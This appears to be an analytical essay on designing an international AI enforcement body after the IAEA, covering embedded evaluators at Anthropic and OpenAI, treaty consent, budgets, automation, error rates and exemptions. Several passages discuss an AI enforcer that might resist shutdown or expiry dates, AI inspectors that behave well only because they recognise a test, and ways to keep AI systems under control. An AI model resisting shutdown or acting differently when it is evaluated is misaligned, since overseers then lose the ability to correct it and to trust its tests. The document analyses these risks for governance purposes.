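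Little has been written about such bodies. Bostrom's paper is seven pages long, and the night-watchman essay summarizes a week's thinking. Neither piece examines whether the limits on an existing inspectorate would carry over to an AI enforcer, and nor does Forethought. The arguments here about each limit are therefore new and untested, and they draw mostly on the IAEA's history.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

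Two leading AI companies have already consented to outside inspection. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, promised "employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge on 12 September, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Both companies also signed up to a White House accord on superintelligence, which included a promise to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

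Anthropic said on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had started giving this access to METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. The terms of that access appear in Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. OpenAI named four assessors a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them have described their terms in detail, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

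| Terms | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Company laptops, offices and internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests and safety documents |
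| Redactions | Only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model designs | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Further limits on publication | No veto by Anthropic | Nothing from staff conversations unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

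METR will also examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The fourth assessor, Goodfire, will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work.

The first published result from Anthropic shows how consent can restrict what the public learns. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators freely gave their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative,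 saying it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

For that assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the one it had described three weeks earlier. The work began in August, so perhaps older terms applied. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, noted few important redactions. Two assessments of different subjects are too few to show a trend, but the conflict between disclosure and secrecy is likely to recur, because evidence that a company is improving its AI dangerously fast may also help its competitors do the same.

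Critics doubt that these arrangements are much of a check. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, close social ties to Anthropic, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. At OpenAI, researchers complained to NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that assessors could not read the company's internal messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

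Gyges is right about authority, because a state that expels IAEA inspectors breaks a treaty, while a company that dismisses its evaluators may only break a promise. Transluce's staff also need OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI decides whether to grant any request for more access, much as a state can reject a named inspector or dispute a visit. But Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. An AI inspectorate should keep these rights to speak publicly, because they expose refusals even when they can't prevent them.

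### Consent when one refusal could endanger everyone

North Korea took years to build its arsenal after leaving the NPT, and other countries have so far failed to get it to give the weapons up. An AI programme could move much faster. If an AI treaty allowed withdrawal on three months' notice, as the NPT does, a state with one large data centre could complete a training run of the size Scher and colleagues want to ban on its second day outside the treaty. Other governments would have to change its mind before the notice expired.

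The night watchman would take away the right to leave. It would prevent anyone from shutting it down or changing its aims except through procedures agreed at the start, and amendments would need a consensus of the major powers. Most of the world's governments might be bound by it without ever having consented.

A treaty could rebuild part of this protection by making inspections of AI training compulsory but requiring each state's consent before inspectors examined anything else, as the IAEA needs consent to add a material to a state's agreement. A state that refuses an agreed inspection may endanger everyone, but refusing to let inspectors take on a new subject usually does not. Changes to the computing threshold would need a separate procedure, because the threshold has to keep up with better training methods.

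The enforcer's powers could also expire after, say, five years unless the parties renewed them. Forethought suggests that the machines in its proposal could switch themselves off once colonies were too far apart to harm each other. On Earth, it would be safer for someone else to control the shutdown, because a machine that resists being shut down might also resist an expiry date. The parties might also fail to agree on renewal even though the danger had not diminished.

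The longer a state would need to build something dangerous after refusing inspection, the more an enforcer could rely on consent. If the state needed two years, other governments would have time to bargain with it and stop selling it chips, which wear out within a few years, so they could tolerate a right to leave. If it needed only a week, they would have to choose between keeping that right and letting the enforcer override it.

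### Budgets for an automated inspectorate

The IAEA's budget has been a poor restraint on new activities, and automation would weaken it further. Salaries and benefits take up 74% of its €436.1 million operational budget, or about €323 million. Suppose AI systems could do nine-tenths of that work at negligible cost:

€436.1 million − (0.9 × €323 million) ≈ €145 million

The agency could then lose two-thirds of its money without cancelling an inspection. The real savings would be smaller, since AI systems cost money to run and someone has to install cameras and collect samples. But governments would still have to withhold far more of their dues than they do now to restrain the inspectors.

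An enforcer with its own income would escape the limit that governments impose through its budget. The night-watchman essay suggests letting the machine earn resources in the world economy, and Forethought's machines might collect taxes. Either income would protect the enforcer from late payment by a large member, which nearly shut down the IAEA, but it would also leave governments with no budget to vote on.

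Governments could ration computing instead. AI inspectors can't work without chips, so the parties could own the data centres that run them and vote on a computing allowance each year. Without a two-thirds vote, the allowance would lapse and the inspectors would stop. Usage records would show how much computing went to each task, and auditors would notice if the inspectors began processing bank transfers.

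A body in charge of the world's AI chips would be unusually well placed to obtain more for its own use. The treaty could forbid it to own chips or earn revenue, and governments could test the rule by cutting off its computing for a day each year while human inspectors stood in. If the AI inspectors kept working during the cutoff, governments would know that they no longer controlled the body's resources.

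### Staff who can refuse, leak or resign

An institution needs people to carry out its orders, and some of them may refuse. *liberty by design up to speed version*, a guide to the political risks of automation, argues that institutions often avoid illegal acts because employees might object or alert the public. It says most soldiers would never fire on civilians, even under direct orders. Full automation removes these restraints, so a commander of an automated army could seize power without persuading any soldiers.

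*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a related difficulty in government departments, where AI agents now act too quickly and too often for any accountable official to review each action. An agent might refuse someone a benefit without legal grounds, and nobody could show which officer had made the decision. Requiring a human to sign every AI inspector's decision would not help much if the human had too little time to review each one.

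AI inspectors would also be easier to redirect. A Director General who wanted the IAEA's 275 inspectors to investigate tax evasion would have to convince, replace or frighten many of them, and some would probably tell their governments. Whoever controls the AI inspectors' instructions could redirect every copy overnight.

But human norms are not a very high standard, as the IAEA's old habit of ignoring undeclared sites showed. The rules for an AI inspector could be public, and outside examiners could test it on thousands of invented cases before it started work. Some cases would include evidence of missiles or fraud, to check that the inspector still investigated only AI training.

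Suppose it passed all 10,000 test cases. By a standard statistical rule, examiners could be 95% confident that its true error rate was below about 3 in 10,000, provided the tests were a fair sample of its real work. If it made a million decisions a year, it could still go beyond its mandate up to 300 times:

3 / 10,000 × 1,000,000 = 300

The sample may also be unrepresentative, since an AI inspector might behave well because it recognized the test. Apollo Research says its work with OpenAI has shown that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour.

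An AI inspector trained to refuse improper orders could in principle be harder to corrupt than a civil servant with a career to protect. It can replace human staff norms only if outsiders can verify that it would refuse improper orders even from its own director. Until they can, some people inside the enforcer should be able to see everything the AI inspectors do and publicly report any abuse. The evaluators at Anthropic are a useful model, but the enforcer must not be able to choose these people, dismiss them or redact their evidence.

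### Judging and enforcing in one body

Separating inspection, judgment and punishment can make enforcement of IAEA safeguards very slow, but it gives people time to find mistakes, such as the forged papers on Iraq's supposed uranium purchase from Niger. The invasion of Iraq went ahead anyway, but without a false finding from the agency to support it. An enforcer that acted within hours of receiving those papers would have punished Iraq for a sale that never took place.

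False alarms would do much more harm if enforcement were automatic. If a body checked 1,000 data centres every month and wrongly raised the alarm in 1% of checks, it would have 120 false alarms a year. An inspectorate could send 120 letters asking for an explanation, but an automatic enforcer would shut down compliant data centres 120 times.

Errors could also spread further. In *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University, warns that AI agents could make legal doctrine more centralized and brittle. If every AI inspector misread a rule in the same way, no other office would be applying it correctly. Bostrom makes a similar point about singletons. A bad singleton has no neighbours, so it would not face the pressures that a badly run state may face, such as losing people to other states or being overtaken or invaded by them.

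The night-watchman essay suggests dividing the work among AI systems. One would decide what action was needed, another would check that it was within the mandate, and a third would carry it out. Alternatively, American and Chinese systems could oversee each other. The protection either arrangement offers depends on what happens when the systems disagree.

Suppose there are three systems, each with an independent 5% chance of a serious hidden flaw. The chance that at least one is flawed is:

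1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

If any of the three systems could act alone, there would be a 14% chance that a flawed system could do harm. If all three had to agree, a wrongful action would require all of them to be flawed, which has a probability of about 0.01% (0.05³), but there would be a 14% chance that a flawed system could block a justified action. Forethought describes a similar trade-off, in which different designs are less likely to fail together, but each added design raises the chance that at least one is flawed. AI systems trained by similar methods would probably share some flaws, so the protection would be weaker than these figures suggest.

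A more useful approach may be to divide the powers by how much damage a mistake would do. An enforcer could be allowed to pause a training run for 72 hours, after which the run would resume unless governments extended the pause. A mistaken pause would delay a company by three days, whereas a missed violation might be impossible to reverse. Only governments could order permanent shutdowns, sanctions or military force. The enforcer would need a way to impose the pause, and reliable devices for controlling chips do not exist yet.

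The case for joining judgment and enforcement is therefore strongest for emergencies that would be over before governments could meet, and very weak for punishment, which can wait.

### Exemptions for the leading AI powers

Today's leading AI powers could try to exempt themselves, as the nuclear powers did in the NPT. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues already gives the United States and China vetoes. The night-watchman essay concedes that China might demand an exception for an invasion of Taiwan. Neither government signed the September 2026 call for the UN to consider an AI body, so other countries may have to offer exemptions to get them to join.

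OpenAI has already secured a small exemption of this kind. Transluce may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may publish results only about released models. Its full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The public will therefore learn least about the unreleased models, which may be the company's most capable.

Exempting the leading powers makes less sense for AI than it did for nuclear weapons. In 1968 a treaty that left five arsenals in place could still prevent a sixth. An AI treaty that exempted the United States and China would probably miss most of the largest training runs, which an enforcer would exist to monitor. Each country also has reason to fear the other's projects and can expect to inspect them only if it accepts inspection in return. That gives some hope of full coverage, although the two superpowers also feared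 each other's warheads and still did not put their own under the NPT.

Covering every country would also help keep an enforcer's powers narrow, because governments that have to admit inspectors want to limit what inspectors can do, as Germany and Japan did in the Additional Protocol talks. If the United States and China had to admit inspectors, they would both want to keep the enforcer out of their banks, laboratories and armies. If they were exempt, they could give it broad powers and let other countries bear the consequences.

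Military AI would be the hardest to cover. IAEA rules let states take submarine fuel out of safeguards. A similar clause for AI would let a government move a banned training run to a military data centre. The United States and China would probably give up such a clause only if each feared the other's secret projects more than inspections of its own.
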